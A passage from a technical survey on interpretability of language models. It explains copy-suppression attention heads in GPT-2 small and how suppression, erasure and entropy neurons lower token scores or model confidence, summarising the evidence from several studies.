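2. **Attention.** $W_{QK}$ matches a token's unembedding direction in $x_D$ with the same token's identity in $x_S$. The score is highest for the position of "love", and most of the head's attention goes there.
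3. **Suppression.** $W_{OV}$ turns the vector at "love" into one that points against the unembedding direction of "love". The head adds this vector to the stream at "and", which lowers the logit of "love" and so raises the probability of "war".

The same steps lower a word's logit even when the word is the right answer. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers put "Mary" into the residual stream, and L10H7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, although "Mary" is correct. McDougall and colleagues confirmed that this attention depends on the name movers by replacing the signal that the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, receive from them with the corresponding signal from sentences about other names. L10H7's attention to "Mary" then exceeded its attention to "John" by only 0.08, and for L11H10 the gap nearly vanished. Without this intervention, the two heads lower "Mary"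 too little to change the model's top prediction.

### Evidence from the weights

The second and third steps imply predictions about the head's weights that can be tested for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on text. For the third step, McDougall and colleagues calculated how attending to each token would change every logit. They represented each attended token by the output of the first layer's MLP, which in GPT-2 small identifies a token better than its raw embedding does. If the head suppresses what it attends to, attending to a token should lower that token's logit more than almost any other logit. For 84.7% of tokens, their own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

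The head behaves similarly on real text. McDougall and colleagues took passages from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and selected cases where L10H7 at one position placed more than 10% of its attention on another. In 78% of these cases, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most. When it was in the top ten but not first, the most suppressed token was usually closely related, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The head therefore seems to suppress a small group of related words.

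For the attention step, they used each token's unembedding direction as the query and compared it with every token as a possible key. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. When they built the query from the token's input representation instead, tokens matched themselves much less reliably. This rules out the possibility that the head simply matches any two similar vectors, which could have produced the first result because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The head's attention therefore responds to the token the model is predicting, not just to the token at the current position.

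This test uses idealized inputs, however, and real queries contain more than a single unembedding direction. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the query on real text, the head's attention to the tokens that mattered often fell substantially. On the name task, the part of the name movers' output at right angles to the name's unembedding direction affected L10H7's attention slightly more than the part along it. They do not know what the other part represents. In their post *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they describe their poor understanding of the head's query as the work's main limitation.

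### What the 76.9% figure measures

To estimate how much of L10H7's behaviour is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does and measured how much of its effect on the output remained. The head's output is a sum with one vector for each earlier token, and they altered it in two ways:

- They kept the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens rated most probable as the next token, and replaced the other vectors with their averages.
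- They reduced each vector to its component along the attended token's own unembedding direction, and kept it only if it lowered that token's logit.

They then compared two distances. $D_{\mathrm{CSPA}}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output with the reduced head (CSPA stands for *copy suppression-preserving ablation*). $D_{\mathrm{MA}}$ is the average divergence when they mean-ablated the head's direct effect altogether. The share of the effect explained is

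$$1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{CSPA}}}{D_{\mathrm{MA}}} = 76.9\%.$$

In other words, replacing the head with its reduced version causes 23.1% as much divergence as removing the head. The figure is not the share of tokens on which the head performs copy suppression, nor a share of the model's performance. It covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of the head's effect on the loss.

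| What the reduced head keeps | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only vectors from the most strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Only components that lower the attended token | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Both, on the 1% of completions the head affects most | 88.1% |
| Full output, but attention computed only from the unembedding direction of each earlier token | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections for every token | 61% |

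The last two rows test the attention step more strictly. Most of the 76.9% figure depends on the head's actual attention weights, which the ablation filters without requiring an explanation of them. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, the filter lets through about 50. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention from predicted tokens alone, they recovered only a quarter of the effect. Adding related words, and a scale and an offset fitted for each token, raised this to 61%. In many of the remaining failures, the real head attended to a capitalized word. They interpreted these cases as copy suppression that their approximation missed, not as a separate function.

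Averaged over all text, the reduced head preserved 82% of L10H7's net effect on the loss, but only 45% of the absolute changes in loss on individual tokens. The same ablations also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a score above 50% is not in itself evidence of copy suppression. But L10H7 scored highest of all the heads tested in the last three layers.

### Why the head lowers the loss

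Most content words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared in a text, so copying is a useful habit. It becomes costly when the model is too confident in it. Suppose that earlier layers give a copied token probability $p$ in a class of contexts, that the token is correct in a share $q$ of them, and that the head subtracts $c$ from its logit. The average loss changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = qc + \ln\!\big(1-p+p\,e^{-c}\big) \approx (q-p)\,c \quad\text{for small } c.$$

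A little suppression therefore helps exactly when $p$ is greater than $q$, that is, when the copied prediction is overconfident. With $p=0.6$, $q=0.4$ and $c=0.5$, the loss falls by about 0.27 when the copied token is wrong and rises by about 0.23 when it is right, for an average fall of 0.07. On the name task, the copied name is always the right answer, so $q=1$ and any suppression raises the loss. A head can therefore raise the loss on every sentence of a narrow test and still lower the average loss on more general text.

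McDougall and colleagues found this kind of benefit on OpenWebText. They looked at the 5% of completions where the head had the largest effect, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. In 80% of the cases they sampled, all three steps were visible: a token from the context was among the model's top ten predictions, L10H7 attended to that token more than to almost anything else, and the token was among the ten that the head lowered most. In one example, the text was "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". The model was about to repeat "Adobe", and suppressing it favoured the correct word, "passwords".

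Over all completions, though, the head hurts almost as often as it helps, even though its average effect is helpful. Most heads in the last three layers, not just those that suppress words, have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions.

The head also makes the model less confident. McDougall and colleagues subtracted each head's direct contribution from the final logits and recalculated the entropy. Most heads lower entropy, but L10H7 raises it more than any other head. To measure calibration, they computed a score that is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that always predicts with full certainty. Most heads raise this score, but L10H7 lowers it. They also write that removing L10H7 changes the model from overconfident to underconfident, but they probably reversed the direction by mistake, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make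 the model more overconfident.

L10H7 is a counterexample to the confidence version of steady refinement, because it responds to a prediction that earlier layers built up and makes it less certain. It is consistent with the loss version, since the average loss falls.

Better calibration may still be a side effect of these heads rather than the reason they form. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that the heads may form to correct crude copying by earlier heads. This would fit the exceptions among function words, since seeing "of" once does not make it more likely to appear later, and so there is no copying to suppress. A third possibility is that the heads cancel each token's tendency to raise its own logit, which results from using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. That cannot be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker,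 in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

### Other tasks and other models

Further work on GPT-2 supports the view that the negative heads suppress copying in general. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used a different method, based only on weights, and classified both negative name movers as performing a suppressing form of name copying. This corroborates the findings about what the heads write, but not about when they attend. McDougall and colleagues also tested repeated sequences of random tokens, where a model can predict each token by copying what followed it the first time. L10H7 opposed this copying more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), a negative mover head played a similar but weaker role when the model answered questions about the colours of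 objects. It split a small amount of its attention among the colour words and gave most of the rest to the first token of the prompt.

Copy suppression can also look like a preference for the truth. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) gave models prompts that state a falsehood and then ask for the fact, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". In GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer over the false one more strongly than any other heads, while attending mainly to the false word. These heads may be suppressing falsehoods. If they are suppressing copying instead, they should also make a true answer less likely when the prompt states it.

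In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two interpretations. They first multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by a factor $\alpha$. GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts at normal strength and on 5,274 at $\alpha=10$. Strengthening random heads in the same layers had little effect up to $\alpha=10$. They then replaced the falsehoods with the true answers, so that copying would be correct. Strengthening the heads now made the model less accurate, and at $\alpha=10$ it gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. The same happened in Pythia-6.9B with a different set of heads, and that model mostly output "the" or "also" instead. These results favour general copy suppression, although a tenfold increase in attention may push the heads well outside their normal range.

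The gain in true answers also depended on whether the answer appeared elsewhere in the prompt. In about 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contained the answer. At $\alpha=10$, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on 23% of the others, where it often gave neither answer. The heads make the copied word less likely, and what replaces it depends on the rest of the network.

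Suppression appeared more specialized in the larger model, Pythia-6.9B. The two GPT-2 heads reduced copying in every category of answer that Campregher and colleagues examined, though to different degrees. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads had a large effect on places and languages but almost none on organizations. Two heads favoured the true answer in some categories and the copied one in others, so they seemed to have no effect when averaged over all prompts. Campregher and colleagues caution that comparing two models from different families cannot establish that size is the cause.

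### Copying develops before suppression

If suppressing heads form to correct crude copying, they should appear later in training than the copying does. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested this order on the name task, using saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. All three models preferred the repeated name for a period early in training. At step 2,000, the 160M model chose the correct name on only 32% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing, while its loss on ordinary text continued to fall.

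At that point, some heads were already copying the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repetition raised the correct name relative to the repeated one in every model. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name the heads read at the first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead, which indicates that they copy whichever name is there.

The suppression came later in training. Dahiya and Blondin picked the head that contributed most to the correct preference at the end of training and traced it back through earlier steps. In the 160M model, it placed less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000, and 93% at the end. Its direct effect on that name's logit went from almost nothing to strongly negative over the same period. They also transplanted only the head's final weights into the step-2,000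 model. This raised the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same procedure closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

The Pythia head pushes down the wrong name, which helps with the task, whereas L10H7 pushes down the right one. The two heads may also work differently. In GPT-2 small, the heads that steer the name movers away from "John" also attend to its second mention, and the Pythia head may partly serve the same function. Its attention and direct effect do not show whether an earlier prediction of the name triggers it, which is the defining step in copy suppression.

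Dahiya and Blondin found the same order of development, with copying before suppression, in two retrained GPT-2 models, though the heads differed between them. They do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to correct, or the order may come from the training data. They suggest testing this by changing the data or intervening during training. These recent tests still use small or older open models, and the detailed account of copy suppression, which follows it from attention to output across ordinary text, covers only one head in GPT-2 small.

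## Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens

The suppressing heads in GPT-2 attend to earlier positions to find the word whose score they lower. An MLP neuron reads only the residual stream at its own position, but it can also write a vector that lowers the scores of particular tokens. That vector has a fixed direction, so researchers can calculate which tokens it affects from the weights alone. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues did this for every neuron in several small models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They found that many neurons lower the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years, and that these neurons are most common in the last few layers.

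### Reading a neuron's role from its weights

Each neuron has an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$. It computes one number $a$, its activation, and adds that multiple of the output vector to the stream:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x + b), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $x$ is the normalized stream, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps negative ones to values close to zero. So when the neuron fires, it almost always pushes the stream along $w_{\text{out}}$ rather than against it.

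The product $e = w_{\text{out}}W_U$ has one entry per token. The entry $e_v$ is how much each unit of activation raises or lowers the logit of token $v$, ignoring the final normalization. Gurnee and colleagues centre the unembedding first, so the effects are relative to the mean over the vocabulary.

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, each with a list of 50,257 effects. To sort them automatically, Gurnee and colleagues describe the shape of each list by two statistics, with $\mu$ for its mean and $s$ for its standard deviation:

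$$\text{skew} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(e_v-\mu)^3]}{s^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(e_v-\mu)^4]}{s^4}.$$

A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis means the neuron affects the scores of a few tokens much more than the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether it raises or lowers them. A neuron that lowered the scores of 1% of tokens by the same amount and left the rest unchanged would have a kurtosis of 98 and a skew of −9.8.

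- A *prediction neuron* has high kurtosis and positive skew. One example raises the integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
- A *suppression neuron* has high kurtosis and negative skew. One example lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- A *partition neuron* raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that do not. An even split would have a kurtosis of only 1, so Gurnee and colleagues look for high variance instead.

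These labels describe only a neuron's direct effect, so they can be misleading for neurons in the middle of the network. They are most reliable in the last layer, where a neuron can affect only the output and where suppression neurons are most common. The labels don't show when a neuron fires or how strongly.

### Prediction neurons come first

Gurnee and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in the random seed used for training. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the layers until just before the end, where suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them. To check whether GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding matrix caused the pattern, they repeated the count on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same result.

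The proportions at each depth recur across seeds much more reliably than individual neurons do. Over 100 million tokens of text, only 1,253 neurons in one copy of GPT-2 medium had activations that closely matched those of neurons in the other four copies, after a correction for chance. In the later layers, almost all of these recurring neurons were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to eleven models from three families: GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint, peaked at about 85% of the depth and then declined. Suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model. In Phi, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, several times the proportions in GPT-2 and Pythia. Phi models perform well for their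 size, but their training data also differs from that of the other models, so we cannot conclude from this comparison that these neurons are the reason.

The logit lens prediction begins to converge on the final output at about the depth where prediction neurons become common. Its KL divergence from the final output keeps falling after these neurons become less common, and in some Pythia models it falls faster. The prediction therefore moves towards the final output on average, even where suppression neurons are densest. This fits the agreement version of steady refinement, although the divergence, like the flip rate, has to reach zero at the output anyway.

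### Firing before the tokens they suppress

Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. For instance, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is more active just before "1970" than at other positions, so it seems to do the most harm where a year is the right answer.

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons fire when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. They also found several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. From this they infer that the network uses them as an *ensemble*, in which each neuron roughly estimates whether, say, a year comes next. Because their errors would be partly independent, the sum would be more reliable and better calibrated than any single estimate.

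A neuron that tends to fire before years can still improve predictions by lowering their scores. In an invented example, suppose 1% of next tokens are years, and a suppression neuron fires before 60% of years and 2% of other tokens. It is 30 times as likely to fire before a year as before another token, but a year follows only 23% of the time when it fires, because other tokens are so much more common. If the rest of the network gives years a probability of 40% at these positions, lowering their logits by 0.5 reduces the average loss there by about 0.06. As with copied words, suppression reduces the loss when the existing prediction is overconfident.

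However, independent errors alone would not produce such a neuron. If its firing were evidence separate from what the other neurons had already used, it should *raise* the log-odds of a year by $\ln(0.60/0.02)\approx 3.4$. Lowering them makes sense only if other neurons have raised them too far, for instance because the same evidence was counted twice. Suppose the probability of a year starts at 1%, and two prediction neurons always fire together on one cue, each adding 3.4 to the log-odds. The probability would rise to 90%, although the correct figure given the cue is 23%. A suppression neuron that fires on the same cue and subtracts 3.4 would bring the probability back to 23%.

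The prediction neurons in this example share their errors, so the suppression neuron corrects those errors rather than adding another independent estimate. Training could also have removed the excess by shrinking the prediction neurons' weights, but a separate suppression neuron is more useful when the cues overlap only in some contexts, because it can respond to the overlap alone.

Lad and colleagues looked for evidence of an ensemble in predictions of the suffix "-ing". They built a set of 24-token contexts, half of which continued with "ing", and picked 32 prediction and suppression neurons associated with that suffix in GPT-2 XL. They then trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to tell from the neurons' activations whether "ing" came next. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model itself. Probes on several neurons did better than any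 single-neuron probe, and groups of prediction neurons beat the model's average accuracy.

The strong results for single suppression neurons support the claim that these neurons fire when their tokens are likely. The better results from combining neurons are weaker evidence that the neurons act as an ensemble. A probe with more inputs will usually do better, and it can give each neuron any weight, positive or negative, whereas the network's weights are fixed. The probe also has an easier task than the model, because it chooses between two answers and the model chooses among 50,257. A more direct test would be to ablate the suppression neurons for one set of tokens and check whether the model becomes overconfident about that set. Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Lad and colleagues ran this test.

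### Deleting and swapping layers

If many components contribute to each prediction, removing any one of them should do limited damage. Lad and colleagues tested this with whole layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of varied text. They either deleted a layer, by replacing its attention and MLP outputs with zero, or swapped it with an adjacent layer.

Lad and colleagues report that models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy when a middle layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbour, and that models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations matters little. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, possibly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and may encourage redundancy, and because each of its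 layers holds a smaller share of the parameters.

The ends of the network behaved differently. Deleting or moving the first layer left the models with very high entropy, meaning that their predictions were spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Lad and colleagues later write that removing or moving the final layer breaks the model, without limiting this claim to Pythia, but their description of the GPT-2 results does not support such a general claim.

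Even for Pythia, the result should be interpreted carefully. Belrose and colleagues had found that only the first layer was crucial. The MLPs near the end of the network write the largest vectors, so zero ablation there may remove a large constant. The swap is better evidence that the last layer has a special role, because both layers still run and only their order changes.

The robustness of the middle layers does not show that predictions come from an ensemble either. A layer can also be dispensable because it does little or because of self-repair, and the average accuracy could hide damage to a small class of tokens.

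### What the "residual sharpening" stage rests on

From these results, Lad and colleagues propose that transformers process text in four overlapping stages:

| Stage | Proposed function |
|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the context |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate next tokens |
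| Residual sharpening | Remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the final distribution |

Lad and colleagues present the scheme as a hypothesis, and the last stage is the most speculative. They found that suppression neurons are densest and MLP outputs are largest in the final layers, and that in some models, including Pythia, the entropy of the logit-lens readout sometimes rises there. They conjecture that the suppression neurons may delete features built earlier, lower the scores of tokens that do not fit, or calibrate the model's confidence.

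The only evidence that suppression neurons cause the rise in entropy is that both occur at the same depth. Attention heads such as L10H7 also raise entropy. So do the *entropy neurons* that Gurnee and colleagues discovered, which work through the final normalization and hardly change the ranking of tokens. The logit lens may also make earlier layers look more confident than they are.

The name of the stage is misleading for these models too, because a sharper distribution has lower entropy. A suppression neuron can change entropy in either direction. Take three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.90. Subtracting 1 from the first token's logit raises the entropy to 1.01 and puts the second token in the lead. Subtracting 1 from the second token's logit instead lowers the entropy to 0.75. The direction depends on whether the neuron's tokens are leading when it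 fires, which cannot be determined from the weights.

After the last layer, only the final normalization and the unembedding use the residual stream. An obsolete feature does harm there only if it changes a logit or makes the vector longer, so removing it is useful only as a correction to the output distribution. This is another difficulty for the idea that the last layer clears away old features.

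Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which the network first makes positive predictions and then sharpens or calibrates them. They treat it as a refinement of iterative inference, not an exception to it. They also suggest that suppression neurons may explain why whole MLP layers lower the leading token's score in the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied. If these neurons mainly correct overconfidence, they fit the loss version of steady refinement but contradict the confidence version, as L10H7 does.

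### Neurons that suppress the current token

Some neurons in the first half of the network also lower the score of a particular token, the one the model has just read. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found them in OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use the ReLU activation function, which turns every negative input into zero, so each neuron is either on or off at a given position.

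Voita and colleagues recorded which neurons fired on each of more than five million tokens. They counted a neuron as a *token detector* if it fired at least 95% of the time when a token from a particular set occurred, and if that set accounted for at least 95% of its firings. In the first selection step, the set could have at most five tokens. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The largest model had 5,351 such neurons.

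They then projected each detector's output vector onto the vocabulary. A detector for "weather" raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", both plausible next words, and lowered the scores of "weather" and "Weather". For more than 80% of the detectors, the output vector pointed away from the tokens that triggered it, though those tokens were not always the ones it lowered most.

Voita and colleagues use this to help explain how the residual stream changes from representing the current token to predicting the next one. The detectors show that the network actively removes the current token's identity, which might also fade as other vectors accumulate on top of it.

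In a logit-lens trajectory, this removal can look like a rejected prediction. The input token often ranks first in the early readouts of OPT-125M. When it later loses first place, the network may never have been predicting that the word would repeat. The early ranking may reflect only that the residual stream still encodes what the model has just read. A suppression neuron in the last layers, by contrast, acts directly on the logits that determine the output.

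The detectors in each layer mostly respond to tokens that earlier layers did not detect. In the 66B model, each layer covers at most about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover more than 10,000. Voita and colleagues call this ensemble-like. Gurnee and colleagues also propose an ensemble, but in theirs several neurons estimate the same thing.

### Neurons that write against what they read

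A neuron can also remove information that isn't tied to any particular token. In the MIT master's thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) compared the input and output vectors of all the neurons in GPT-2 medium and GPT-J. The strongest alignments were mostly within a layer, although Kearney had expected each neuron's output to line up with the inputs of neurons in the next few layers, which would suggest that it passes information to them. Many neurons' output vectors lined up with their own input vectors. Kearney called a neuron a *preserve neuron* if the two vectors point in the same direction and an *erasure neuron* if they point in opposite directions.

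To see what an erasure neuron does, let $r$ be its input direction, scaled to length 1, and leave out the bias and normalization. Its output changes the stream's component along $r$ from $x\cdot r$ to

$$x\cdot r + \sigma(x\cdot r)\,(w_{\text{out}}\cdot r).$$

If $w_{\text{out}}\cdot r = -1$ and $x\cdot r$ is large and positive, the two terms nearly cancel. If $x\cdot r$ is negative, GELU returns a value close to zero and the component hardly changes. A single neuron of this kind can therefore remove a feature only on one side of zero.

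Kearney's explanation resembles the earlier guess by Elhage and colleagues that such components free up room in the stream. Preserve neurons would do the opposite, strengthening important features against interference. This interference occurs because features in the stream are not fully separate, so writing one can disturb others.

Kearney tested the idea on a few neurons of each kind, using text from the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English. The test has two parts:

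1. Measure the stream's component along $r$ before the MLP, then again after adding only the one neuron's output. With an erasure neuron, the values became less spread out and moved closer to zero, and they correlated much less with the original values.
2. Correlate the component before the MLP, $x\cdot r$, with the component that the whole MLP writes, $\mathrm{MLP}(x)\cdot r$. Then remove the neuron and calculate the correlation again. With an erasure neuron in place the correlation was modest, and it rose substantially when Kearney removed the neuron. With a preserve neuron in place it was high, and it vanished or even turned negative after the removal.

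The first part shows that a single neuron can erase much of what the stream holds along one direction. In the second part, only the size of the change is informative, because removing an erasure neuron is almost bound to raise the correlation. Such a neuron writes more strongly against $r$ the larger $x\cdot r$ is. To erase the information completely, the MLP would have to write the exact opposite of what it reads, which would give a correlation of −1. A modest correlation that rises when the neuron is removed shows that the neuron counteracts the rest of the MLP, but not that the original information has disappeared.

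All the neurons in this test came from layer 1 of GPT-2, which Kearney chose because it seemed to have the highest share of both kinds. Gurnee and colleagues later found a related pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. Almost all the neurons that fire on a very large share of tokens have nearly opposite input and output vectors, and most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. They list this among the results they do not fully understand.

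Erasure neurons are weak evidence about late suppression because their definition does not involve the unembedding. An erasure neuron lowers a token's logit only if the direction it erases happens to contribute to that logit. If a late-layer erasure neuron's input direction matched a token's unembedding direction, the neuron would lower that token's logit more the further ahead the token was. This is roughly what L10H7 does, but the neuron would act within a single position, without attention.

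### The depth pattern in looped models

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted prediction and suppression neurons in *looped* models, a newer kind of architecture that passes the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before producing an output. Looping adds computation without adding parameters. Some looped models also have separate opening and closing layers that run only once.

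The proportions of both kinds tended to follow the same pattern as in ordinary transformers. In most of the looped models, the neurons were concentrated in the closing layers. Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, runs a block of 24 layers four times and has no closing layers. Its prediction and suppression neurons are in the repeated block, so the stream moves towards a prediction at the end of each loop, and the next loop continues from there.

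Blayney and colleagues found a non-monotonic trajectory when they decoded Ouro, a looped model, with the logit lens on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test. Within the later loops, accuracy fell in the early layers and recovered towards the end. They interpret the fall as the early layers converting the stream out of the form that the unembedding can use, so the fall need not mean that the model had moved away from a correct answer. Ouro's training summed the loss from every loop, which would encourage a usable prediction at the end of each one. Across the looped models they examined, entropy did not fall meaningfully from one loop to the next, so extra loops did not make the models much more confident.

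Blayney and colleagues treat the neuron counts as secondary evidence because the weights are the same in every loop, so the counts cannot show whether the neurons behave differently from one pass to the next. The classification is also less reliable for many newer models. Llama, on which one of the looped models builds, uses gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly negative. When the activation is negative, a neuron whose output vector lowers the scores of year tokens raises them instead. In such models, researchers cannot distinguish suppression from promotion by skew alone and also need to record the sign of each neuron's activation on real text.

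## Neurons that lower confidence without changing the ranking

A neuron can make a model less confident without lowering the score of any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues found the first clear example in GPT-2 medium while examining neurons with large weights. They expected these neurons to be important because their weights had stayed large despite weight decay. Most were fairly uninteresting and fired mainly at the start of a text. But the neuron with the 15th-largest weights, in the last layer, had almost no direct effect on the logits. Its effects varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron in the model.

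A last-layer neuron can influence only the output, so it seemed odd that training preserved large weights that barely affected the logits. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the neuron works through the final normalization and called it an *entropy neuron*.

### How a longer vector flattens the distribution

The unembedding maps some directions in the residual stream to nearly zero. Adding a vector along one of these directions barely changes the logits directly, but it makes the stream vector longer, so the final normalization shrinks the other components.

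Suppose the part of the residual stream that the unembedding maps to logits has a norm (length) of 3 and gives tokens A, B and C logits of 4, 3 and 0. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of norm 4 at right angles to that part. The total norm becomes $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so the normalization divides by 5 instead of 3, and every logit shrinks to three fifths of its value.

| | A | B | C | Entropy |
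|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 4 | 3 | 0 | |
| Probabilities before | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Logits after | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 | |
| Probabilities after | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.83 |

The ranking stays the same because all the logits shrink by the same factor. Raising the *temperature*, which divides the logits before sampling, from 1 to about 1.67 would have the same effect. The change raises the loss by 0.17 if the actual next token is A, but lowers it by 0.23 if the token is B and by 1.43 if it is C.

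In general, if the readable part has norm $v$ and the neuron adds a vector of norm $n$ at right angles, the logits shrink to $v/\sqrt{v^2+n^2}$ times their original size. With $n=1$ in the example, they would shrink by only 5%, so an entropy neuron needs large weights. In GPT-2 the ranking can still change slightly, because LayerNorm adds its learned bias after the division, and the bias's contribution to the logits does not shrink.

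Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea by fixing the neuron's activation at various values and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. At high values, the normalization's divisor became much larger and entropy rose, while the rank of the true next token mostly stayed the same. The loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident.

They also found a neuron one layer earlier whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886). Increasing its activation made the divisor smaller and the model more confident. They found a more pronounced pair in GPT-2 small.

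This experiment set the activations artificially, so it did not show that the model uses these neurons to regulate confidence on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases where a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered entropy, and suggested that the mechanism might be more complicated. In those cases, the stream may already have had a negative component along the neuron's direction. If that component were −4, adding 4 would cancel it, reduce the norm from 5 to 3 and make the model more confident.

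### Separating the effect of normalization

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured the effect of entropy neurons at their natural activations. They mean-ablated a neuron and recorded the mean absolute change in loss, called the total effect (TE). They then repeated the ablation with the normalization's divisor fixed at its value from the run without ablation, which gave the direct effect (DE). The quantity $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ estimates the share of the effect that passes through the divisor.

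In the worked example, removing the neuron's vector while still dividing by 5 leaves the logits at 2.4, 1.8 and 0, so the direct effect is zero and the estimated share is 100%. Removing any other component can also shorten the vector being divided, which reduces the divisor and enlarges what remains. This is one source of self-repair.

Stolfo and colleagues ran the test on 25,600 tokens of web text with six entropy neurons from GPT-2 small and 100 randomly chosen neurons. The total and direct effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons.

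To find the directions these neurons write to, they then decomposed the unembedding matrix into directions ordered by *singular value*, which measures how strongly the matrix scales each one. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, and the singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around number 755. Training has therefore left about a dozen directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. These form an effective *null space*, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into it. The null space is surprising because it reduces the stream's capacity to represent different predictions.

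In GPT-2 small, the last-layer neurons with the largest share of their output vector in the null space also had the largest effects through normalization. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar group in LLaMA2 7B, where ablating these neurons changed entropy but rarely changed the top-ranked token. They also examined GPT-2 medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, and described the results as broadly consistent.

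Normalization explains about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. These percentages are rough, because averages of absolute changes in loss do not have to add up to the total. A large absolute change also does not show whether a neuron improves predictions on average. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that the models differ because of their architecture and training. They found that dropout enlarges the null space, which may make entropy neurons more likely to form.

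### Entropy neurons on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues tested when entropy neurons become active by giving GPT-2 small 100 passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. Attention heads called *induction heads* predict the repeated text by copying the token that followed the current one the first time. The model's loss and entropy both fell during the repetition, as expected, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed considerably.

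Of these neurons, 11.2378 (number 2378 in the last layer) had the largest effect. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average from the first half, entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Entropy was already low during the repetition, so even a 70% fall was a small absolute change. For two other neurons, the same intervention slightly raised entropy, so not every neuron in the group lowers confidence in this setting.

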